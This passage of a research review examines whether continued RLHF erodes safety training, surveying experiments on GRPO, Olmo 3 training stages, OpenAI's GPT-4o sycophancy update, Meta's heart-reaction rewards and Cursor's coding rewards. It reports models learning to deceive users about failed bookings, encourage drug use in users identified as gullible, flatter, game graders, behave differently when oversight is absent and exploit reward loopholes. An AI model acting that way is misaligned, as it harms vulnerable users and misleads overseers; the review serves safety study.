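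These were finished models with different training histories, so the audit cannot isolate the effect of GRPO. DeepScaleR, one of the GRPO models, was built on a DeepSeek model that had already been trained on another model's reasoning. On the toxicity prompts, DeepScaleR's divergence from the instruct model was 346, and the DeepSeek model's was 357. Much of the drift that the audit attributes to GRPO may have come from the earlier training.

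### From correct answers to human preferences

RLHF with PPO or GRPO also learns from the model's own responses, so it should have part of the same advantage over SFT. Forms of RLHF that use stored comparisons, such as DPO, may not, because SimPO behaved like SFT. Training on comparisons between the latest model's responses falls between the two, and Chen and colleagues' results with regularly refreshed data suggest that it could be enough to get the advantage.

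The reward is a bigger obstacle. The theorem in *RL's Razor* assumes that every correct answer earns the same reward, so training can settle on the correct answer nearest the model's starting point. A learned reward model gives almost every response a different score. A correct maths answer can't earn any more reward, but a chat response can nearly always score a little higher by being warmer, longer or more compliant, so training can keep moving the model away from its starting point.

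A learned reward is also unlikely to be independent of safety, the condition under which the covariance formula predicts no change. Raters may prefer direct answers to refusals, or the reward model may have learned to score direct answers higher. If safety declined because unsafe answers earned higher rewards, using on-policy data would not prevent it, since training would make the unsafe answers in the model's own samples more common.

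Even a reward that a computer can check may favour unsafe behaviour. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gave models tasks that limited what they were permitted to do, but in which crossing a limit could earn reward. Before training, the model completed the task safely in 72.9 percent of attempts under restricted permission. Training on task reward alone cut this to 25.0 percent, while training with an added penalty for violations raised it to 91.7 percent. Cho and colleagues' nearly flat results for the instruct models may therefore be due as much to the choice of tasks, in which harmful behaviour earned no reward, as to reinforcement learning.

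Training on human preferences has weakened safety behavior in at least one controlled experiment. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO to models using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. Refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 9.1 points in one version of the model and 6.8 points in another whose late pretraining had included safety material. The fall was only 1.0 to 1.6 points on AdvBench, whose requests are blatant, but 11.7 to 15.5 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall was forgetting and how much was the model learning to comply because voters preferred it. Because DPO learned from stored votes, the experiment also doesn't show whether refusals would have fallen less under on-policy RLHF with the same preferences.

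Nearly all of these comparisons also cover only one stage of training. Over several rounds, each solution is close only to the model that round started from, so small changes can still add up.

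## What has been measured when RLHF follows earlier safety training

The most direct test of the erosion argument would continue RLHF on a safety-trained model for several rounds, using ordinary prompts, and measure safety after each round. Few published experiments come close, and the closest has only one later round. Most of the other evidence comes incidentally from developers and auditors who scored successive versions of a model for safety without isolating what caused the differences.

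### A round of helpfulness training

Sabbaghi and colleagues began with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Neither had strong safety behaviour, and Mistral had hardly any. They trained both models for safety with GRPO on the 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts described earlier, using two passes through the prompts for Mistral and three for Qwen.

Sabbaghi and colleagues then ran GRPO again to train for helpfulness, using 15,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which includes many complex requests such as multi-step coding tasks. An existing reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored the answers. The main comparison covers five versions of Mistral, one safety-trained with ordinary GRPO and four with a modified algorithm meant to make safety training harder to undo. They adjusted the KL penalty so that all five moved about equally far from their starting points.

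Safety fell in all five versions. Answers became much longer on average, and harmful answers became more detailed. The versions that stayed safer gained less in helpfulness.

The safety measure was one minus the StrongREJECT score, which depends on the content of the answers, so it can fall even if the model refuses just as often. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests before and after the round, but the average score of those 20 answers rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The safety measure falls from 0.92 to 0.84. It would fall by the same amount if the answers were no more detailed but the model complied with 40 requests. The longer answers suggest that added detail explains at least part of the decline in Mistral, and refusal rates from before and after the round would show how much.

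The safety training in this experiment was light. Mistral's safety behaviour came almost entirely from 2,000 prompts, and the next stage used 7.5 times as many. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 90,000 safety prompts in the SFT data for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The effects of heavier safety training might last longer, but this experiment cannot test that.

The models were also small. In a related test, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave the same kind of safety training to Mistral and to Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a range of settings. Safety fell as the models moved further from their safety-trained versions, but it fell less in the larger models. If the same is true of RLHF, the result for Mistral may overstate how much safety a large commercial model would lose in one round. Such a model goes through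 more than one round, however, and this experiment doesn't show whether a second would add to the loss.

### Forgetting or reward-driven change

Sabbaghi and colleagues interpret the decline as a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward could have caused the decline directly if some UltraFeedback prompts were harmful and the reward model scored detailed answers above refusals. The reward could also have caused it indirectly if the model learned to write long, thorough answers to ordinary prompts and then did the same for harmful ones.

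The trade-off between safety and helpfulness fits both explanations. A version that learned less of the new style on ordinary prompts would probably also use less of it on harmful ones.

Forgetting unrelated to the reward may also have contributed. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained models on GSM8K solutions, safety fell even though school maths gives a model no reason to help with harmful requests. Mistral lost more safety than Qwen, possibly because it was worse at the maths and so received larger updates. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the result shows that the safety behaviour was fragile but does not show that it faded in the same way during RLHF.

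Repeating the round without any harmful prompts would rule out their direct effect, and adjusting the reward so that length no longer increased it would show how much of the loss came from the new style. If a decline remained after both changes, it would be much better evidence of forgetting.

*Hummer* (2024) offers some evidence that the reward affects how much safety training is lost, though the effect was small compared with that of supervised fine-tuning. It introduces a preference dataset designed to reduce conflict between goals such as helpfulness and safety. When the researchers fine-tuned reward models on this dataset to emphasise particular goals and used them to train policies, the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose by 0.4 percentage points on average. The rise was three to four times as large, about 1.2 to 1.6 points, when the reward models learned from UltraFeedback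 or from Anthropic's comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning on Dolly, the collection of ordinary instructions, raised the share by nearly 12 points.

### Safety scores between training stages

Safety can be tracked through more of training in some open models because their developers release a version from each stage. Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B, including the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages of two branches. The Instruct branch answers directly, and the Think branch writes out its reasoning first. Each version responded once to each of 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Another language model judged whether the final answer gave harmful help.

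The table combines these results with scores that developers published for their own models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports an average over six safety tests for its 405-billion-parameter model.

| Model and measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, unsafe answers, AILuminate | 4.8% | 8.9% | 9.8% |
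| Olmo 3 Think, unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think, unsafe answers, AILuminate | 13.8% | 18.2% | 15.3% |
| Olmo 3 Think, developers' score (higher is safer) | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Tülu 3 405B, developers' score (higher is safer) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

In five of the six rows, safety declined during DPO, the stage that trains the model on preferences. It then improved during reinforcement learning in four of those five. The clearest decline was in the Instruct branch on AILuminate, where unsafe answers rose from about 58 to 107 out of 1,200 during DPO.

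The developers' own safety score for Olmo 3 Think improved after DPO, unlike in the other set of results. Both teams tested the released model, so the difference probably comes from their prompts, judges or sampling settings. A developer who relied on only one of these tests could misjudge whether a stage had weakened safety.

Other results from Latif and colleagues show how easily measured safety can shift by a few points. Turning on the reasoning mode of four Qwen3 models raised their rates of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points, with no change to the weights. They also compared a model with a version trained for safety using GRPO, twice, on 200 prompts with the same recorded settings. The trained version was 3.0 points less safe in one run and 5.5 points safer in the other.

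The rise in the Instruct branch looks more reliable. When Latif and colleagues retested the branch's SFT version at several sampling temperatures, its rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate stayed between 5.2 and 6.4 percent up to a temperature of 1.0. The 8.9 percent measured after DPO is well above that range.

#### What the stages had in common with RLHF

The first premise of the erosion argument is that the new prompts do not exercise safety behavior. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think came close to meeting this premise, since it used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. All three safety measures of the Think branch improved during this stage. The reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 405B used only mathematical prompts, and the model's safety score rose by 1.2 points. Training without safety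 prompts therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, at least when most of the rewards are for verifiable tasks.

The results of the DPO stage of Olmo 3 Think are harder to explain by a lack of rehearsal, because about 6 percent of its 200,000 prompts came from safety datasets. For each prompt, the developers used an answer from Qwen3 32B as the preferred response and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected response, regardless of which was safer.

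This method could have rewarded some unsafe answers, but it probably favoured safe ones overall. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, Qwen3 0.6B with reasoning turned on gave unsafe answers to 52.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 20.0 percent for Qwen3 8B. They did not test the 32B version. If it was at least as safe as the 8B version, the preferred answer to a harmful request would have been the safer of the two far more often than the less safe one. The increase in unsafe answers would then have to come mainly from interference caused by training on the other 94 percent of the prompts. This is only an inference, and the developers' own score does not show a decline in safety.

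In another group of Olmo 3 models, safety varied widely with the training task. The developers trained five versions directly from the base model with reinforcement learning, skipping SFT and DPO. On SORRY-Bench, the models gave unsafe answers to 10.3 percent of requests after training to follow precise instructions, 25.7 percent after training on code, 35.1 percent after mathematics, 55.7 percent after general requests and 20.2 percent after a mixture. These models had no safety training to forget, so the differences reflect the effects of each kind of training. The high rate after training on general requests is a concern for RLHF because users' prompts are also general.

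The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent of the requests, but Latif and colleagues tested it without the chat format they used for the other five versions. Comparisons among those five are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the base model.

### What developers have reported about the order of training

*SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that safety tended to decline or be forgotten when the model went on to train on complex tasks. Partly for this reason, the developers used two stages of reinforcement learning, first for general ability and then for safety, values and general ability together. They also expected a more capable model to learn safety better.

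Other developers also put safety training late. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several stages of reinforcement learning that each combine instruction following, human preferences and the use of software tools. The later stages also include safety training. Between stages, the developers looked for the model's weakest behaviours and changed the training data to address them. *ACLArena* assumes a similar order for training AI agents, with safety training as the final stage.

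Putting safety training last may protect released models, but the finished model's score then cannot show how much safety the earlier stages removed. Outsiders would need scores from just before the final stage to measure that loss.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses the opposite order, starting reinforcement learning with RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness and then training on other subjects, including mathematics and code. The developers left mathematical prompts out of the RLHF stage because the reward model scored them less reliably than a program could, and including them had lowered results on a mathematics competition by 2 percent. Comparing safety scores after each stage would be a good test of whether the model forgets its harmlessness training.

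In 2022, Anthropic trained new reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. None of these updates built on an earlier policy, so they are limited evidence of how continued RLHF affects earlier safety training.

Meta reported a loss of capability between RLHF versions of Llama 2, which became worse at rhyming. A loss of refusals might be larger or smaller, and Meta would have been less likely to notice it by reading ordinary outputs.

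### A long run without safety training

Continued reinforcement learning may also change why a model behaves safely, even if its refusal rate stays the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this possibility in the experiment on OpenAI's o3 mentioned earlier. They tested versions from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

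They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader (the automated process that scores answers) rewarded completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then attempted coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise they had made to a supervisor.

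| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow more closely the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. The versions differed much less when the documents contrasted the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership, with no mention of a grader. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to any preference it read about.

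The run included no safety training, so the experiment cannot show that reinforcement learning removed any. The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the experiment hardly shows later training corrupting an honest model. The run also trained capabilities, so its effects may differ from those of RLHF on users' prompts. The attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, described earlier, did not find the same effect.

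The result still matters for measuring retention. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that follows its grader's preferences may do well on safety tests but behave differently when oversight is absent or flawed. A model could therefore refuse 98 percent of harmful requests before and after a round of RLHF, even if its refusals came to depend more on what it expected a grader to reward. The refusal rate would not reveal this change, but a developer could look for it by running the same pair of document sets on the model before and after the round.

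## What happens when users' approval is the reward

The third premise of the erosion argument is that later training tends to make answers less safe. Training on mathematics gives this premise little support, and it is most plausible when the reward comes from users' approval, because some users approve of answers that harm them. Approval is gameable feedback if a model can get it by harmful means such as flattery, deception or manipulation.

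### How users' ratings differ from those of paid annotators

Paid annotators usually follow written guidelines and have no personal stake in the answer, whereas users rate answers to their own questions by whatever standard they like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes several resulting weaknesses. People like to have their views confirmed. They rate an answer immediately, although bad advice may take weeks to cause harm. They also can't see everything a chatbot does, so they may give it a good rating for a hotel booking it never made.

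Paid annotators have some of the same weaknesses, but a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share. A model can learn much more about a user from their messages and stored history, so training can teach it to treat users differently.

People tend to rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones. Participants rated answers from a sycophantic model, which flattered and agreed with them, about 9 percent higher in quality, and they trusted that model more.

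It is less clear whether users favour agreement more than annotators do. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three collections of human preferences. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users, HH-RLHF's judgements from Anthropic's crowdworkers, and Community Alignment's from annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

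| Conversations | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a claim by the user | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

Overall, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the users did, but the users favoured it far more when their moral claims were wrong or the stakes were high, which is where agreement does the most harm. The collections also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the difference in raters may not explain the whole gap.

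A preference for agreement can affect training even if it is weak on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers the model gives before training. This result closely resembles the covariance formula for safety, with sycophantic answers in place of unsafe ones.

The evidence on refusals is mixed too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two collections of real chats and found that refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses. They were about equally common after positive, negative or no feedback from the user, so most complaints were about poor answers. But *EvalTree* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena votes between a toxic answer and a non-toxic one, which was often a refusal. Voters preferred the toxic answer 51 percent of the time and the non-toxic one 28 percent,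 and the rest were ties.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training, for several rounds on feedback that it could game. They used other language models to simulate the users in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all.

| Setting | Situation | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
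|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by drugs, theft, violence or a similar habit | Support for the temptation | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking succeeded |
| Advice | A user is unsure about a harmful step, such as skipping medication | A good experience after taking the step | Play down the risks |
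| Politics | A user's question hints at their views | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

Each round had four steps:

1. The current model held conversations with simulated users.
2. The simulated user rated each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The researchers trained the model on these examples with KTO, the algorithm that needs only a good or bad label for each response. The new version then went back to the first step.

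The original model behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether it was all right to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to avoid getting caught.

This speed is surprising because KTO training included no examples of harmful answers for the model to copy. It could only reinforce answers the model already gave. An answer that was slightly more validating than the rest got a better rating and became more common, and the next round started from there. The harm built up as it does in the repeated-rounds calculation when the unsafe answer gets the higher reward.

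The result held for other models and another training algorithm. Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful. Training only on the best conversations, instead of using KTO, gave similar results but took longer and was less reliable.

### Harm aimed at a small minority

Because most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Gameable users approved when the model validated a harmful wish, while the others preferred kind but honest advice. The model's input included notes on each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

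Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the other 98 percent properly. In a version with 10 percent gameable users, the researchers gave the trained model the same message from a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work, but varied the notes about him. The model told him to take a small hit when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but helped him plan a week without the drug when they described him as willing to examine his addiction.

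The model could pick out gameable users even when nothing described them as gullible. In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was a favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had when the notes mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may make a model more careful at first. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

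In a post about the study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, Williams and Carroll argue that the absolute number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5 percent of its training text is about Paris. If they are right, a larger user base would make the problem worse, because even a very small minority of users would supply enough examples.

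The targeting also shows that the model had not forgotten its safety training. It still gave good advice to most users, and when the researchers asked whether recommending substance use was ever excusable, it said no. The model learned to make an exception because training rewarded it for doing so, which makes this reward-driven change. A developer who tested the model only on typical users would see almost perfect retention.

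### More safety data, better scores, similar harm

Williams and colleagues mixed two public sets of safety comparisons, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. If forgetting were the cause of the harmful behaviour, this should have helped, but it reduced the behaviour only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in others, even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the training data.

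Yet it improved scores on standard tests. Lower scores in the table are better. The first test measures how much a user's stated opinion sways the model's answers to quiz questions, and the second measures how much it sways the model's feedback on a piece of work. The third gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
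|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with HH-RLHF data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model trained with added safety data scored better than the original on all three tests, although it still encouraged users' harmful wishes. This is probably because the safety data resembled the tests more than they resembled the therapy conversations. The model could therefore earn both kinds of reward by behaving well on one kind of prompt and badly on the other. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no worse than the original, because none of the test prompts contained the cue that triggered the harmful behaviour.

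The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering changed the form of the deception. The trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking. For example, it told a user who wanted a film festival pass that watching so many subtitles could be tiring. The user did not learn of the error, and the filter did not remove the conversation. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* compares this to whack-a-mole, since the incentive remains after each fix.

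In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still became harmful. Williams and Carroll suggest that the model extrapolated from the remaining examples, in which the more validating of two acceptable answers consistently got the better rating. If so, training can push a model towards unsafe answers without ever rewarding one. Developers would need to correct the preference for validation among safe answers as well as remove the unsafe ones.

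### How much simulated users can show

All of this feedback came from simulated users, whom the researchers instructed to respond in gameable ways. The researchers therefore assumed that such users exist, and the experiment cannot show how common they are. Some of the situations were also artificial, since the booking tool always failed and harmful steps in the advice setting reliably led to good experiences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does.

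Their main reply is the 2 percent result. If training can find and exploit a small minority of users, the simulation only has to be realistic for a few people. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports an OpenAI estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Not all of them would reward harmful validation, but even a small percentage of users can include many vulnerable people.

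The reply is only partly convincing. In the 2 percent experiment, the other 98 percent of users were also discussing personal problems in the therapy setting, and the simulated users rated every conversation. In a real product, such conversations would be mixed with requests for recipes, essays and code, and very few would be rated. A live batch might therefore contain too few gameable examples for the model to learn from.

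Training on real users' approval could also be worse in some respects, because users may reveal more about themselves than a short character note does, and a product with memory can store this information for months. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile right before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. A model trained on the approval of users whose profiles it can see would start with that tendency.

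The experiment therefore shows that if the reward favours harmful answers for some recognisable group of users, a few rounds of training can overcome a model's safety training for that group. Only evidence from real products can show how often the reward favours harmful answers in this way.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April and late that night changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. It began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, which took about a day.

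The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

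OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, not harm to the users themselves.
- In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, people liked the new model.
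- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested those on users. Four employees told them that users preferred the winning version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Users' approval therefore influenced the update twice, first as a training reward and then as a reason to choose that version. The KL penalty applies only to the training reward, since it doesn't affect which finished model a developer releases.

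OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. A gradual change like this can pass every comparison if developers compare each new version only with the one before, so they also need to compare it with a fixed older version.

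### Forgetting or a changed balance of rewards

In its explanation, OpenAI describes a change in the balance of rewards and does not suggest that training on new prompts overwrote an older skill. If each update starts from a base model, as seems likely, the April version also had no earlier chat training to forget.

A small calculation shows how a modest change in the balance could have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point less than an honest one on the primary reward but two points more on users' ratings. If the ratings have a weight of λ and the primary reward has the remaining 1 − λ, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

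$$2\lambda-(1-\lambda)=3\lambda-1$$

The advantage is negative when λ, the weight on users' ratings, is below one third and positive when it is above. Suppose also that the reference model flatters 10 percent of the time and β is 0.1. The best policy then flatters about 4 percent of the time when λ is 0.3 and about 45 percent when λ is 0.4. At 0.4, flattery earns more total reward even though the primary reward is still higher for honesty.

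The quick effect of the new system prompt partly supports this reading. OpenAI said the prompt removed much of the harm before the rollback began, so the model could evidently still give more balanced answers. This rules out complete erasure, but the behaviour may have been intact and no longer triggered. A clearer test would repeat the update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models, but OpenAI's account does not include this comparison.

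Extra practice on old safety examples can counter forgetting, but when users' approval is the reward, the developer has to change what the reward favours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change its use of feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily. This could help with advice that feels good now and does harm later, but it depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, because the sycophantic version had also brought people back more often. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

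### Heart reactions at Meta

Companies had used signals from live users before. The company behind the Chai chatbot app trained a reward model on signals such as how many messages a user then sent. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes using the reward model to choose the best of several candidate replies, without changing the chatbot's parameters.

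In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a model on a signal of users' approval, the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and they often mark the end of a chat, so the people who supply this reward are not typical of all users.

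Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different reward weights for hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
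|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The signal clearly worked as a reward, though the 9.7 percent gain has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, roughly 1 to 19 percent. Replies became more cheerful but not longer. The most visible side effect was that the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. This came from the data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart because people often react at the end of a chat.

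Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated and that the reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals. Meta counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, so a refusal could score badly without annoying the user. This would explain the apparent conflict with the finding that refusals are no more common before complaints than before praise.

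Meta tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. It used a different set of prompts for each reward, and the safety prompts were adversarial. The prompts for the heart reward came from the live product, and no other reward applied to them, so the model could have earned reward directly for complying with a harmful request among them. Adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts also cut safety's share of the total weight from 30 to about 23 percent, much as OpenAI's new signal diluted its primary reward.

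Han and colleagues compared the two versions trained on hearts with one trained the same way without them, not with the model before training. The decline in safety is therefore not a measure of forgetting, since the versions trained on hearts may have lost some safety or just gained less of it. The paper attributes the trade-off mainly to the smaller gain, because more training effort spent on hearts leaves less for the other goals.

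### Accepted code at Cursor

Cursor's reward depends more on whether the model's work was useful. For its autocomplete model, Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simple scheme: 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and nothing if the model stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

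so it pays to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 percent. The actual reward is more complicated. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. In this case, optimising for approval taught the model to interrupt less.

Jackson and colleagues report that edits by Composer, the coding model, stayed in users' code 2.3 percent more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 percent. Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in the reward. Besides making the invalid tool calls described earlier, it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The share of replies with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

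Cursor argues that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object when they don't get it. That is plausible for faults users notice, but code that runs and has a security hole could stay in a project for months and count as a success, much like the invented bookings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Neither of Cursor's posts reports how refusals or other safety behaviour changed, and developers have little reason to rate such behaviour while writing ordinary code.

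## Whether the drift leads to toxic output

Toxic output is language that insults, threatens or abuses someone, or expresses hatred of a group. A model can become much less safe without producing any, for example by politely explaining how to build a weapon (compliance with a harmful request) or warmly encouraging a user to go back to a drug (harmful flattery). Evidence about either of these behaviors is therefore of little use in judging toxicity.

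Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested chat models that outside developers had altered to refuse less. An altered Llama-2-7B gave toxic output on 10 percent of the test prompts, compared with 6.3 percent for Meta's chat version. An altered Gemma 2 2B did so on only 0.8 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for Google's version, so weakening refusals does not always make a model toxic.

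The erosion argument also applies less directly to toxicity than to refusals. A batch of requests for recipes and emails doesn't train a model to refuse, but it can still train it to be civil, because most users would give an insulting reply a lower rating. Toxicity could still increase if the raters enjoy abuse, if the abuse appears only on kinds of prompts missing from the batch, or if the training strengthens a broader tendency to behave badly.

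### Users who teach abuse

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users led it to post racist and abusive messages. Some users told Tay to repeat their words. Microsoft said Tay would learn from conversations but published little about how, so it is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it copied on command.

Meta's BlenderBot 3 was a later attempt to learn from the public. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. Users could give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it. Meta planned to train on this feedback in large successive batches rather than update the model during conversations. A separate safety classifier checked users' messages and the model's replies.

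Crowdworkers judged 31 percent of a sample of users' messages to be poor, and 42 percent of those, or about 13 percent of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. Users flagged only about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 replies (0.16 percent) as rude. These figures come from the first release, before Meta had trained the model on feedback from the public site, so they show how hostile the input was but don't measure drift.

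The effect of hostile users depends on the training method. Shuster and colleagues describe a method that trains a chatbot to imitate the human side of its conversations, which would teach it the users' rudeness directly. RLHF uses users' messages only as prompts and reinforces only the model's own replies. To make the model abusive, hostile users would have to provoke an abusive reply and then approve of it.

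Suppose a share h of users give an insult one point, the rest take one point away, and a polite reply scores zero. The average reward for an insult is

$$h-(1-h)=2h-1$$

so if the model cannot tell users apart, insults pay only when more than half of the users like them. But hostile users are easy to recognise from their messages, and in their conversations an insult earns the full point. The model could learn to abuse those users and stay civil with everyone else, much as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target the gameable 2 percent. A taste for toxic answers may not be confined to a few trolls either, given that voters on Chatbot Arena preferred them to non-toxic ones, which were often refusals.

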